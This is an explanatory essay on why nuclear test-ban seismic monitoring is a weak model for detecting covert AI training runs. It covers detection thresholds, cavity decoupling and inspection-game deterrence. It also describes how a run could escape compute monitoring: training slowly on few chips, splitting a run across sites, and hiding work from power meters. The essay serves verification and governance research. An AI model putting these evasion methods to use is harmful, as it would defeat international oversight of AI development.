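# Why nuclear test-ban monitoring is a poor model for detecting hidden AI training runs

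## Test-ban monitoring, AI training runs and the comparison between them

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. An organisation in Vienna monitors for explosions with a worldwide network of sensors, some of which can detect an underground test from thousands of kilometres away. People who want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence often cite this network as a precedent, though the comparison fails in more respects than it holds. Many of the limits they propose would ban the training of AI models above a certain size, or require developers to declare it, and enforcing such a rule requires a way to detect undeclared training runs. They argue that since instruments can detect a secret bomb test from abroad, instruments might be able to detect secret training too.

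### The treaty and its network

In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, explains why in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on arms control and AI. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban needed inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The 1996 treaty was meant to extend the ban to underground tests.

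The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because all 44 states named in one of its annexes must ratify it first. By 24 September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Neither threat had led to a known nuclear explosion by September 2026, and North Korea remains the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

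The treaty's preparatory commission, usually known as the CTBTO, nonetheless runs a monitoring network called the International Monitoring System. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 stations as certified, meaning that they meet the technical requirements and supply data the organisation trusts. The stations use four technologies, and the seismic stations are divided into two groups.

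| Technology | What the stations pick up | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic, primary | Waves through the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | Waves through the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves through the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
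| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |

The first three technologies register the energy of an explosion. Radionuclide stations collect any radioactive material that escapes, which can show that the explosion was nuclear. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, and it also detects earthquakes, meteor strikes and non-nuclear explosions, such as the 2020 Beirut port explosion. The CTBTO detects and locates events but leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

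### What a seismic station records

A seismometer converts ground motion into a voltage. Modern instruments respond to movements as small as the spacing between atoms in a crystal, so the constant trembling of the ground usually limits what they can detect. Wind and ocean waves cause most of it, and traffic and industry add to it. According to the CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring*, engineers prefer remote sites on hard rock for this reason. Many primary stations are arrays of nine to 25 sensors spread over several kilometres or more. Combining the sensors' readings makes a weak signal stand out from the noise and shows the direction it came from.

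An underground explosion sends several kinds of wave through the Earth. P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, arrive first. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, travel at about 60 percent of that speed, and surface waves arrive later still. Analysts use the delay between the P-waves and S-waves to calculate the distance to the explosion. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometres a second, a station 1,000 kilometres away records the S-waves about 83 seconds after the P-waves. Analysts then look for the place and time that best fit the arrivals at several stations. Some waves fade little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, so stations outside a large country can monitor its interior.

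Two different quantities describe the size of a test. Yield is the energy the explosion releases, in kilotons of TNT. Magnitude describes the waves that reach the stations, on a logarithmic scale: one unit less means waves a tenth as large. The instruments supply the magnitude, and analysts have to work back from it to the yield. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government, gives the usual relation as

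m = A + B log Y

where m is the magnitude from the body waves (the P-waves, in practice), Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. For most past tests above about one kiloton, B is 0.75. The value of A depends on the place, because some rock carries waves better than other rock. It is 4.45 for the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada. A reading of 4.45 therefore means one kiloton in Kazakhstan and about 3.4 kilotons in Nevada. For the same reason a network's detection threshold, the smallest event it will catch with a stated probability, starts out as a magnitude and becomes a yield only once someone has specified the geology.

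### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets or improves the weights. In each step, chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjust the weights slightly. A large run repeats this step a great many times. Training also includes later stages in which developers improve an existing model by rewarding good answers, since these change the weights too. Inference, which is using the finished model to answer questions or do work, does not change the weights.

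The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token of training text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from the early 2020s, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision usually used for training, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10,000 chips would need 29 days. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one data centre, a building or campus with the electricity, cooling and fast internal network to keep them working together. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents.

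A compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which legal rules apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at about 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and developers who cross it must notify the EU's AI Office, according to *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post on finding hidden training runs. The Act does not ban these models, but since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on their developers.

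Proposals for treaties go further. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which any training run above a set amount of computation would be illegal unless it was declared in advance and monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft of a stricter treaty, written by researchers rather than negotiated by governments. It would put AI chips under continuing supervision. According to the draft, inspectors would probably have to stay on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off, until remote methods mature.

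### How people use the comparison

A cap on training compute superficially resembles a limit on nuclear tests, since both restrict a physical quantity and need a monitor that can find violations above some size. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, uses a cap on the compute spent on training new models as its example. It calls verification the central problem of Cold War arms control and argues that AI now needs similar tools. It suggests that Australia should help build them, partly because the country already hosts 21 facilities of the test-ban network. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the matter, draws on the same history in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It cites Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988,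 in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

Neither piece claims that anyone can detect training from another continent, as seismometers can detect nuclear explosions. Both mainly draw on the test ban's history of institutions and research, in which scientists built instruments that made an agreement easier to accept. This is a reasonable use of the history, since the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the treaty's verification system. But the monitoring methods in these proposals work close to the chips. The Lowy Institute suggests measuring electricity use in working data centres, and Amodo is building taps for their internal networks. The Joint Verification Experiment also relied on measurements taken on site, with the host's consent.

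*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early scholarly treatment of the comparison. Baker found no earlier research that examined the analogy's verification side closely, and reviewed three families of nuclear agreement. In nonproliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow capped missiles and bombers, and each side counted the other's by satellite and, later, by inspection. Test bans rely mostly on distant sensors. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system of each family. That is encouraging, though the record contains only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in it. The IAEA's older, weaker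 system did fail. It concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon using undeclared ones.

Baker lists the objections that states would probably raise to monitoring AI and checks whether a nuclear system has overcome an objection at least as serious as each one. Governments might refuse to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States might also object to the cost of inspections, but rough calculations put the direct cost at or below what they already accept for nuclear inspections. The lack of precedent also looks manageable, since nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems could be reduced to a size that arms control has handled before,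 if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited system that they can expand.

Little of the optimism in that conclusion comes from the test ban. Baker's plan depends on mechanisms built into advanced chips and on inspectors who confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. Among nuclear verification methods, it most closely resembles the IAEA's on-site inspections of reactors.

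Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from the nuclear field, complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI writers conflate two sorts of verification with different purposes. IAEA safeguards apply within a state, to establish that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian and to raise the alarm in time if material goes missing. Arms control operates between states, which agree on a limit and on a way to check each other's compliance. Its methods range from the very intrusive, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to the "entirely remote", which is how Panda and McKeon describe the test-ban network. That description fits the sensors, because stations elsewhere can record a bomb test without the testing country's cooperation, but the treaty also provides for on-site inspections once it is in force.

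Their distinction is useful for sorting AI proposals. The failures of the seismic comparison count against the more ambitious hope that one government could detect another's secret training run remotely and without its cooperation. They do not count directly against the draft agreement on superintelligence, which compares its chip monitoring to IAEA safeguards.

Even that hope applies to only some of the three ways Daley says a compute limit can fail. One is a secret cluster of chips, which is a detection problem because the cluster exists and the monitor has to find it. Of the three, this is the most like an underground test.

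Spreading one run over several firms or countries creates what Daley calls an accounting and attribution problem. A monitor might know about every data centre involved and still miss the violation, because each share of the work is below the threshold and nobody has added the shares together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore warns that it may be hard to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips. Better sensors would help less here than records of who owns which chips and how those chips have been used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects whistleblowers and the tracking of chip ownership to keep working when training moves to relatively small clusters.

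Better algorithms also change what a compute threshold means. A given number of FLOP produces a more capable model as training methods improve, whereas a kiloton is always the same amount of energy. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If a government sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP because the ability takes that much today, 1.25 × 10²⁴ will be enough three years later. A developer could then declare the run and legally train a model with that ability while staying well under the limit. Daley adds that some new abilities need no new training run, because an existing model can do more when it is given more computation during use.

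## What makes a test-ban detection threshold meaningful

The test-ban treaty sets a legal limit of zero, which an advisory group's statement (CTBTO, 2019) calls the "Zero-Yield" understanding. No network can enforce that limit, because the waves from a small enough explosion are lost in the ground's natural vibration. The detection threshold is therefore separate from the legal limit and refers to the smallest explosion the instruments can reliably detect. A compute threshold is also a legal limit, and writing it into a treaty does not give anyone a way to detect a run that exceeds it.

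### What the threshold consists of

Seismologists state a detection threshold in four parts: the size of the event, the probability of detecting it, the region where it happens and the number of stations that must record it. The National Research Council uses a probability of 90 percent and requires at least three stations, enough to estimate a location. An example is "magnitude 3.4 in Asia, with 90 percent probability, at three stations." A statement such as "the network can detect a 100-tonne explosion" is not a threshold because it omits the probability and the region.

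A single station gives only a rough distance and direction, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), an earlier review for the US government. Analysts need a better location to know which country an event happened in, or whether it was too deep to be an explosion. Inspectors would need one too, because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The three-station requirement also filters out many detections. At the prototype data centre that preceded the one in Vienna, analysts could not match 40 percent or more of a day's detections to any event, usually because the source was too small for three stations to record.

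This requirement makes the threshold depend on how many stations are within range. If three stations are within range and each has an independent 90 percent chance of recording an event, all three will record it only 73 percent of the time. With five such stations, the chance that at least three record it rises to 99 percent.

### From yield to a signal at a station

The energy of an explosion first has to get into the rock. Soft rock takes it up badly, so an explosion there may need ten or more times the yield to produce the same magnitude as one in hard rock. In clay or water, a tenth of the yield or less may be enough. The Chinese test site at Lop Nur has hard rock that carries waves as well as eastern Kazakhstan's, so the same relation between magnitude and yield applies there:

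m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45, ten kilotons 5.20 and 0.1 kilotons 3.70.

The result for 0.1 kilotons is probably too high. The slope of 0.75 comes from past tests in which engineers buried larger devices deeper, where less of the energy turned into seismic waves. At a fixed depth the slope is 1. The National Research Council doubts that testers would scale the depth of a very small explosion to its yield, so it uses a slope of 1 below magnitude 4, which gives magnitude 3.45 for 0.1 kilotons. The table follows the council's practice and adds hard rock in regions that carry seismic waves poorly, using Nevada's constant of 4.05.

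| Yield | Magnitude where waves travel well | Magnitude where waves travel poorly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 kilotons | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 4.05 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.80 |

When the waves reach a station, they have to stand out from the background motion of the ground there. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the wave divided by the size of that motion. Suppose a one-kiloton explosion produces a P-wave 30 times as large as the noise at some station. A 0.1-kiloton explosion, one magnitude unit smaller, produces a wave three times as large as the noise, which software can still pick out. At 0.01 kilotons the wave is only a third as large as the noise, and the station misses it unless it can combine readings from many sensors. The noise also changes with the weather, so a station might record the 0.1-kiloton explosion on a calm day and miss it in a storm. A threshold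 therefore has to include a probability of detection.

The same ratio allows analysts to put an upper limit on the signal from a test they did not detect. India exploded a nuclear device on 11 May 1998 and said it carried out two more tests, both below a kiloton, on 13 May. One station had recorded the first explosion at more than 1,000 times the noise, but the regional stations that had picked it up detected nothing two days later. Analysts could not rule out a test, but the National Academy of Sciences calculated that the signals from any test on 13 May must have been at least 500 times smaller than those from the first explosion, a difference of about 2.7 magnitude units.

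### The network's published thresholds

In late 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data, the network's detection threshold was magnitude 3.8 for the whole world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. The National Research Council converts the worldwide figure to an explosive yield of 220 tonnes where seismic waves travel well and 560 tonnes where they travel poorly. The corresponding yields for Asia, Europe and North Africa are 90 and 220 tonnes.

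A one-kiloton test is above both thresholds in either kind of region. A 0.1-kiloton test would be just over the threshold for Asia at Lop Nur, with a magnitude of 3.45, but well under it in Iran, where waves travel poorly and the magnitude would be 3.05. The conversion from magnitude to yield also depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.75 instead of 1, magnitude 3.4 at Lop Nur would mean a yield of 40 tonnes, less than half the council's figure.

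The National Academy of Sciences had forecast that a complete network of 50 primary stations would have a detection threshold of 30 to 60 tonnes across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. The council expected completing the network to lower the 2007 threshold magnitudes by 0.1 or 0.2 in Asia and much of Africa. The United States can detect smaller explosions in places that concern it by using more stations closer to the source, and the council put the threshold there at about 20 tonnes.

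The latest official figure looks worse than all of these. CTBTO (2026) stated in February that the network could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The network has gained stations since 2007, so it is unlikely to have become less sensitive. The new figure is close to the council's 560 tonnes for poor rock anywhere in the world, and it refers to identifying an event as a possible nuclear test, which can be harder than detecting it. It is probably a cautious estimate for the whole world rather than for any one test site.

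### Cavity decoupling

The formula assumes that rock closely surrounds the device. In cavity decoupling, the tester explodes the device inside a large underground chamber. Most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas in the chamber instead of crushing and melting rock, so the seismic waves are weaker. With a decoupling factor of 70, the explosion produces the same signal as a normal one with a seventieth of its yield. A detection threshold of 0.1 kilotons therefore rises to 7 kilotons for a decoupled test.

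The United States reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70 in a 0.38-kiloton test in 1966. A Soviet test of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976 achieved a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Both tests took place in salt, and nobody has tried the method with a nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is much more common. The National Academy of Sciences did not consider hiding a 7-kiloton test plausible, because the tester would have to dig the chamber in secret, seal in the radioactive gas and avoid exceeding the planned yield, perhaps for several tests in a row. The Academy concluded that no country could reliably hide a decoupled test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. This limit depends on a judgement about the whole operation, whereas the threshold for an ordinary explosion comes mostly from measurements.

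Decoupled tests are still a concern. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting them (NNSA, 2026). The United States accuses China of having carried out a decoupled test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

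The public evidence concerns signals far below the threshold. CTBTO confirms that its network detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, in the same part of western China. A station in Kazakhstan recorded the signals, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that a US official put the magnitude at about 2.75. If the source was an ordinary explosion in hard rock, the formula with a slope of 1 gives a yield of about 20 tonnes. With a decoupling factor of 70, the same magnitude would mean 1.4 kilotons.

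CTBTO said that it could not determine the cause with confidence from these data alone. Its two estimated positions are almost 60 kilometres apart, too far for one inspection area to cover both. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a search of several geological databases that found no seismic event at the test site on that date. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that the data centre missed, or no test at all. The published seismic data are not enough to determine which is right.

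### The conditions behind the threshold

A government can use a threshold in kilotons to judge how large a test it might be missing, but only if seven conditions hold. Some of these conditions are disputed even for nuclear tests.

1. The energy comes out at once and in one place. A nuclear explosion takes a small fraction of a second, so stations receive a sharp signal that analysts can time and trace to one point. Spreading the energy out weakens the signal. Mining companies usually fire many small charges in sequence, which makes weaker waves than one explosion of the same total yield. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that such a blast could hide an ordinary nuclear test of at most about a tenth of its own yield. For nuclear tests this condition is secure.

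2. The signal leaves the host's territory. Otherwise the monitor would need the host's permission to look for it. Seismic waves meet this condition easily for large tests, but below a kiloton the signals at distant stations can be too weak, and the monitor needs stations within about 1,600 kilometres. Western seismologists had used distant stations to document most Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan as they happened. When recordings from closer stations became available after the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists found 26 more tests there, most of them below a kiloton.

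3. The signal grows with the thing that the treaty bans. Otherwise analysts could not turn a magnitude into a yield. They can correct for known differences in rock, but decoupling is a more serious problem, because the tester chooses it and the monitor may not know. Some critics have claimed that a state could hide 20 or even 50 kilotons in this way. The National Academy of Sciences replied that even a factor of 70 would leave the signals of such explosions far above the network's threshold.

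4. The background is stable and known. Without this, analysts could not calculate how often the network would miss a test of a given size, or how many innocent events they would have to examine. Lowering the threshold adds work quickly, since earthquakes become about ten times as common with each unit of magnitude. The background does vary, but seismologists can measure it as it changes. NORSAR, a Norwegian research organisation, has calculated the largest event that could have gone unnoticed at Russia's Arctic test site at any given moment. The answer is usually below magnitude 2.5, though earthquakes elsewhere in the region sometimes push it higher. People once worried that a state might hide a test in the waves from a large earthquake. Stations close to a test site have made that much harder, because they record waves that even the largest distant earthquakes do not reliably drown out.

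5. Analysts can recognise the type of source. A detected event is no evidence of a violation if it could equally well be an earthquake. At distant stations, analysts need a signal about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold to identify its source, which corresponds to about three times the yield. Closer stations can remove most of this gap, though the National Research Council wanted more research on regions such as the Middle East, where some of the necessary waves fade quickly. One limit remains even with good data, because seismic waves alone cannot distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a single chemical charge of similar size at the same depth.

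6. A second, independent trace can confirm the first. The usual one is radioactive gas, though satellites may also photograph the digging. Independence matters because a tester who hides one trace may still leave the other. A decoupling chamber muffles the seismic waves without reducing the radioactive material, and the National Research Council expects gas to escape more easily from such a chamber than from an ordinary test. This condition is weaker for small tests, which produce less material and may not leak enough for a distant station to detect.

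7. The violations that slip below the threshold matter less. Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing* makes this the purpose of monitoring: any test small enough to hide should be too small to have military value. It cites the National Academy of Sciences for the view that a one-kiloton test would be of little use to a country trying to build larger weapons, especially a country with little testing experience. In the 1950s President Eisenhower was willing to accept a ban even though monitors might miss tests of up to a few kilotons. Yet some US senators voted against the treaty in 1999 because they feared that other countries would gain from secret tests. The American complaint about 2020 also assumes that very small signals can matter, either because small tests are useful or because decoupling can make a larger one look small.

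The last condition, that hidden tests have little military value, is the hardest to settle with instruments because it depends on what a particular country's weapons programme could learn from a small test. A state with long experience and old test data might learn more from a 100-tonne test than a beginner would. Better seismometers can strengthen the case that hidden tests have little value only by reducing the size of test that can be hidden.

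### How likely detection has to be

Seismologists compare networks using a standard 90 percent chance of detection. Some AI researchers set similar targets. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates how many inspections are needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. Neither percentage is enough to judge whether a state would be deterred, because that also depends on what the state could gain or lose.

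Avenhaus and Canty, in *Compliance Quantified*, treat this as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state that complies gets zero. A state that cheats gains d if nobody catches it and loses b if somebody does. If p is the chance of being caught, the average result of cheating is

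(1 − p)d − pb

Cheating pays only when this is above zero, which means

p < d / (d + b)

or, in words, when the chance of being caught is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

Suppose a state values a secret test at 1 and the penalty for getting caught at 4. The critical probability is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the state gains 0.5 on average by testing. With a 25 percent chance it loses 0.25, so it does better to comply. A chance far below 90 percent is therefore enough to deter this state. A 90 percent chance would deter any state that values a secret test at less than nine times the penalty.

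So a network can deter tests that are smaller than its threshold. The probability of detection falls gradually as explosions get smaller, and a test with a one-in-three chance of exposure may still not be worth the risk. The National Academy of Sciences points out that a weapons programme would often need a series of tests, which gives the monitor more chances to detect one. If each of three tests has an independent 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 27 percent. That would deter the state in the example if it needed all three tests to gain anything. But the chances may not be independent, because a method that hides the first test may also hide the others.

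False alarms make deterrence harder. If the inspector wrongly accuses a compliant state with probability α, and each accusation costs that state f, then compliance has an average cost of αf. The critical probability rises to

(d + αf) / (d + b)

In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a cost of 1 raise it from 20 to 22 percent. The inspector could accuse fewer innocent states by demanding stronger evidence, but would then miss more violations.

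Avenhaus finds another problem when the inspector is free to skip inspections. An inspector who expects compliance would rather skip the inspection than risk a false alarm, but a state that expects no inspection would rather cheat. In the model, the inspector can solve this by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance the false-alarm rate it will accept, which should be the lowest rate that still makes cheating unattractive. The test-ban network partly resembles this arrangement, since its primary stations report continuously, regardless of how trustworthy a country seems.

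In all these formulas, p is the chance of being caught and punished, which is lower than the chance that some station records a signal. Analysts also have to identify the event as a nuclear test, and other governments have to accept the evidence and act on it. The events of June 2020 were detected but not identified as nuclear tests. If no penalty would follow, b is zero and the critical probability is 100 percent, so even excellent monitoring would deter nobody. On-site inspections could help turn a doubtful signal into evidence, but they can't take place until the treaty is in force.

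## A sudden explosion and a training run that can be slowed down

A nuclear weapon always releases its energy at once, and a threshold in kilotons depends on this. The chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second, because its own heat blows the device apart. A tester who wants a one-kiloton explosion can't weaken the signal by making the explosion last longer. One kiloton of energy released evenly over a month would be about 1.6 megawatts of heat. A small reactor can produce that without disturbing any distant seismometer, but a weapons designer would learn nothing about bombs from it.

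A tester could replace a one-kiloton explosion with ten of 0.1 kilotons, which release the same total energy. In the hard rock at Lop Nur, each would have a magnitude of 3.45 instead of 4.45. But each would be just as sudden as the larger explosion, and together they would be a poor way to find out whether a design works at its full one-kiloton yield.

Training can be divided without any such loss. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and the result is the same whether the next step comes a second or a week later. Developers also save the weights to disk regularly in case of a crash, and can resume from the saved copy. An operator can therefore train slowly on a few chips, or pause and resume, and still get the same model.

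### Chips, speed and time

The size of a training run is a product of three quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × time in seconds

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days, and the operator can choose how many chips to use and therefore how many days the run takes.

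The electrical load depends on the number of chips. Parshall estimates that a server uses about 1 kilowatt for each H100 in practice, since it also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. Cooling adds 30 to 110 percent. Parshall assumes 60 percent, which gives 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Electrical load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 160 megawatts |
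| 10,000 | 290 days | 16 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.6 megawatts |

All three runs exceed a given compute threshold by the same amount. A seismologist who knows the geology can convert an explosion's yield into a seismic magnitude, but converting 10²⁶ FLOP into megawatts also requires knowing how long the operator lets the run take. Total FLOP alone therefore does not determine how strong a signal the monitor has to find.

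Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The formula gives a training time of 67 days and a power load of 26 megawatts. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would have taken almost two years but drawn only 2.6 megawatts.

Going slower does not change the total number of hardware failures to expect or the total electricity used. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days of that training, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 1,400 failures, whether it took one month or eight years. Either way, it would use about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity, close to the energy of a 100-kiloton explosion.

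A monitor with a trusted electricity meter might therefore hope to ignore the pace of a run and add up the energy it uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how far this works. Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total computation, and random errors in the meter average out over a long period. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

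In their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 41 percent of that capacity. Watching for longer does not remove this uncertainty, since the calculation already assumes a perfect meter. The figure fell to 5.9 percent only under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the monitor rerun the declared work under known conditions.

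### The longest run worth starting

The formula allows an operator to train on 100 chips for 79 years. The practical objection is that somebody else would build a better model in the meantime. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this objection into a calculation for a hypothetical developer with a fixed budget and deadline who buys all the chips when training starts. Starting later lets the developer buy better chips but leaves less time to use them.

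Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that lasts L years and ends at the deadline T then performs an amount of computation proportional to

L × e^(g(T − L))

This is largest when L = 1/g. A run that starts earlier loses more by using older chips than it gains from the extra time. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 for hardware alone, which means a doubling every two and a half years and a longest useful run of 3.6 years.

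Better training methods have the same effect as better chips, because the developer needs less computation for the same result. Growing budgets also reward waiting. When all three are growing, their rates add:

L = 1 / (hardware rate + methods rate + spending rate)

With improvements in hardware and training methods and growth in spending all included, the 2022 estimates gave a longest useful run of 6.5 months. Parshall uses Rahman's newer estimates, in which the hardware a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, the efficiency of training methods by 3 and spending by 3.5. The formula uses the natural logarithms of these numbers, which add up to 2.67 a year, so the longest useful run is about 4.5 months.

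Under a treaty that slows progress, the limit is much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop progress in chips and methods altogether, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. After corresponding with the people who drafted the agreement, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in methods and 3 percent in spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49 a year and give a limit of 740 days. A longer run would be wasteful. Suppose the developer wants a model in four years. Starting now gives four years of training at today's level. After a two-year wait, each year of training is worth 2.7 of today's, so the remaining two years are worth 5.4.

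If a training run's length is limited, a given number of FLOP implies a minimum load, which also depends on chip speed. The table uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and Parshall's higher figure of 7.9 × 10¹⁴, which assumes training with eight-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers double an H100's peak speed but are less precise.

| Size of run | Time limit | Smallest load at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip | Smallest load at 7.9 × 10¹⁴ |
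| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 months | 34 megawatts (21,000 chips) | 17 megawatts (11,000 chips) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 740 days | 6.3 megawatts (3,900 chips) | 3.2 megawatts (2,000 chips) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.5 months | 340 megawatts (211,000 chips) | 170 megawatts (107,000 chips) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 740 days | 63 megawatts (39,000 chips) | 32 megawatts (19,800 chips) |

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts. If the whole run is in one place, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs more power than that in every row of the table, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs more at present rates of progress but less under the treaty. The draft agreement would ban runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP. At the slower chip speed, 39 chips could complete a run of that size in 740 days while drawing 63 kilowatts, about as much as fifty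 American households use.

So a treaty that slows AI progress also makes slow, quiet training more worthwhile. If it stopped progress, all three rates would be zero and the formula would set no limit. Newer chips lower the power load further, and Parshall's figures imply that an air-cooled server from Nvidia's next generation needs about 30 percent less power for the same computing capacity.

The limit is also soft. In the basic model, a run twice as long as the limit still gets 74 percent of the maximum computation the budget could buy by the deadline, and one three times as long gets 41 percent. A company in a commercial race would not accept such losses, but a government trying to hide a training run might.

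*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a forum post based on 95 past runs, concludes that the model's upper limits are plausible but that the model does not describe how developers make these decisions. The longest run lasted six months, which fits most versions of the limit. But the chips in an average run were two and a half years out of date, and developers who trained for less time did not generally have better hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before a deadline wastes less money than the model assumes.

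Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original argument, still defends the limit and now estimates it at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The estimate leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI reasons that developers can add newly bought chips during a run. The training times of the largest language models have grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around 2027.

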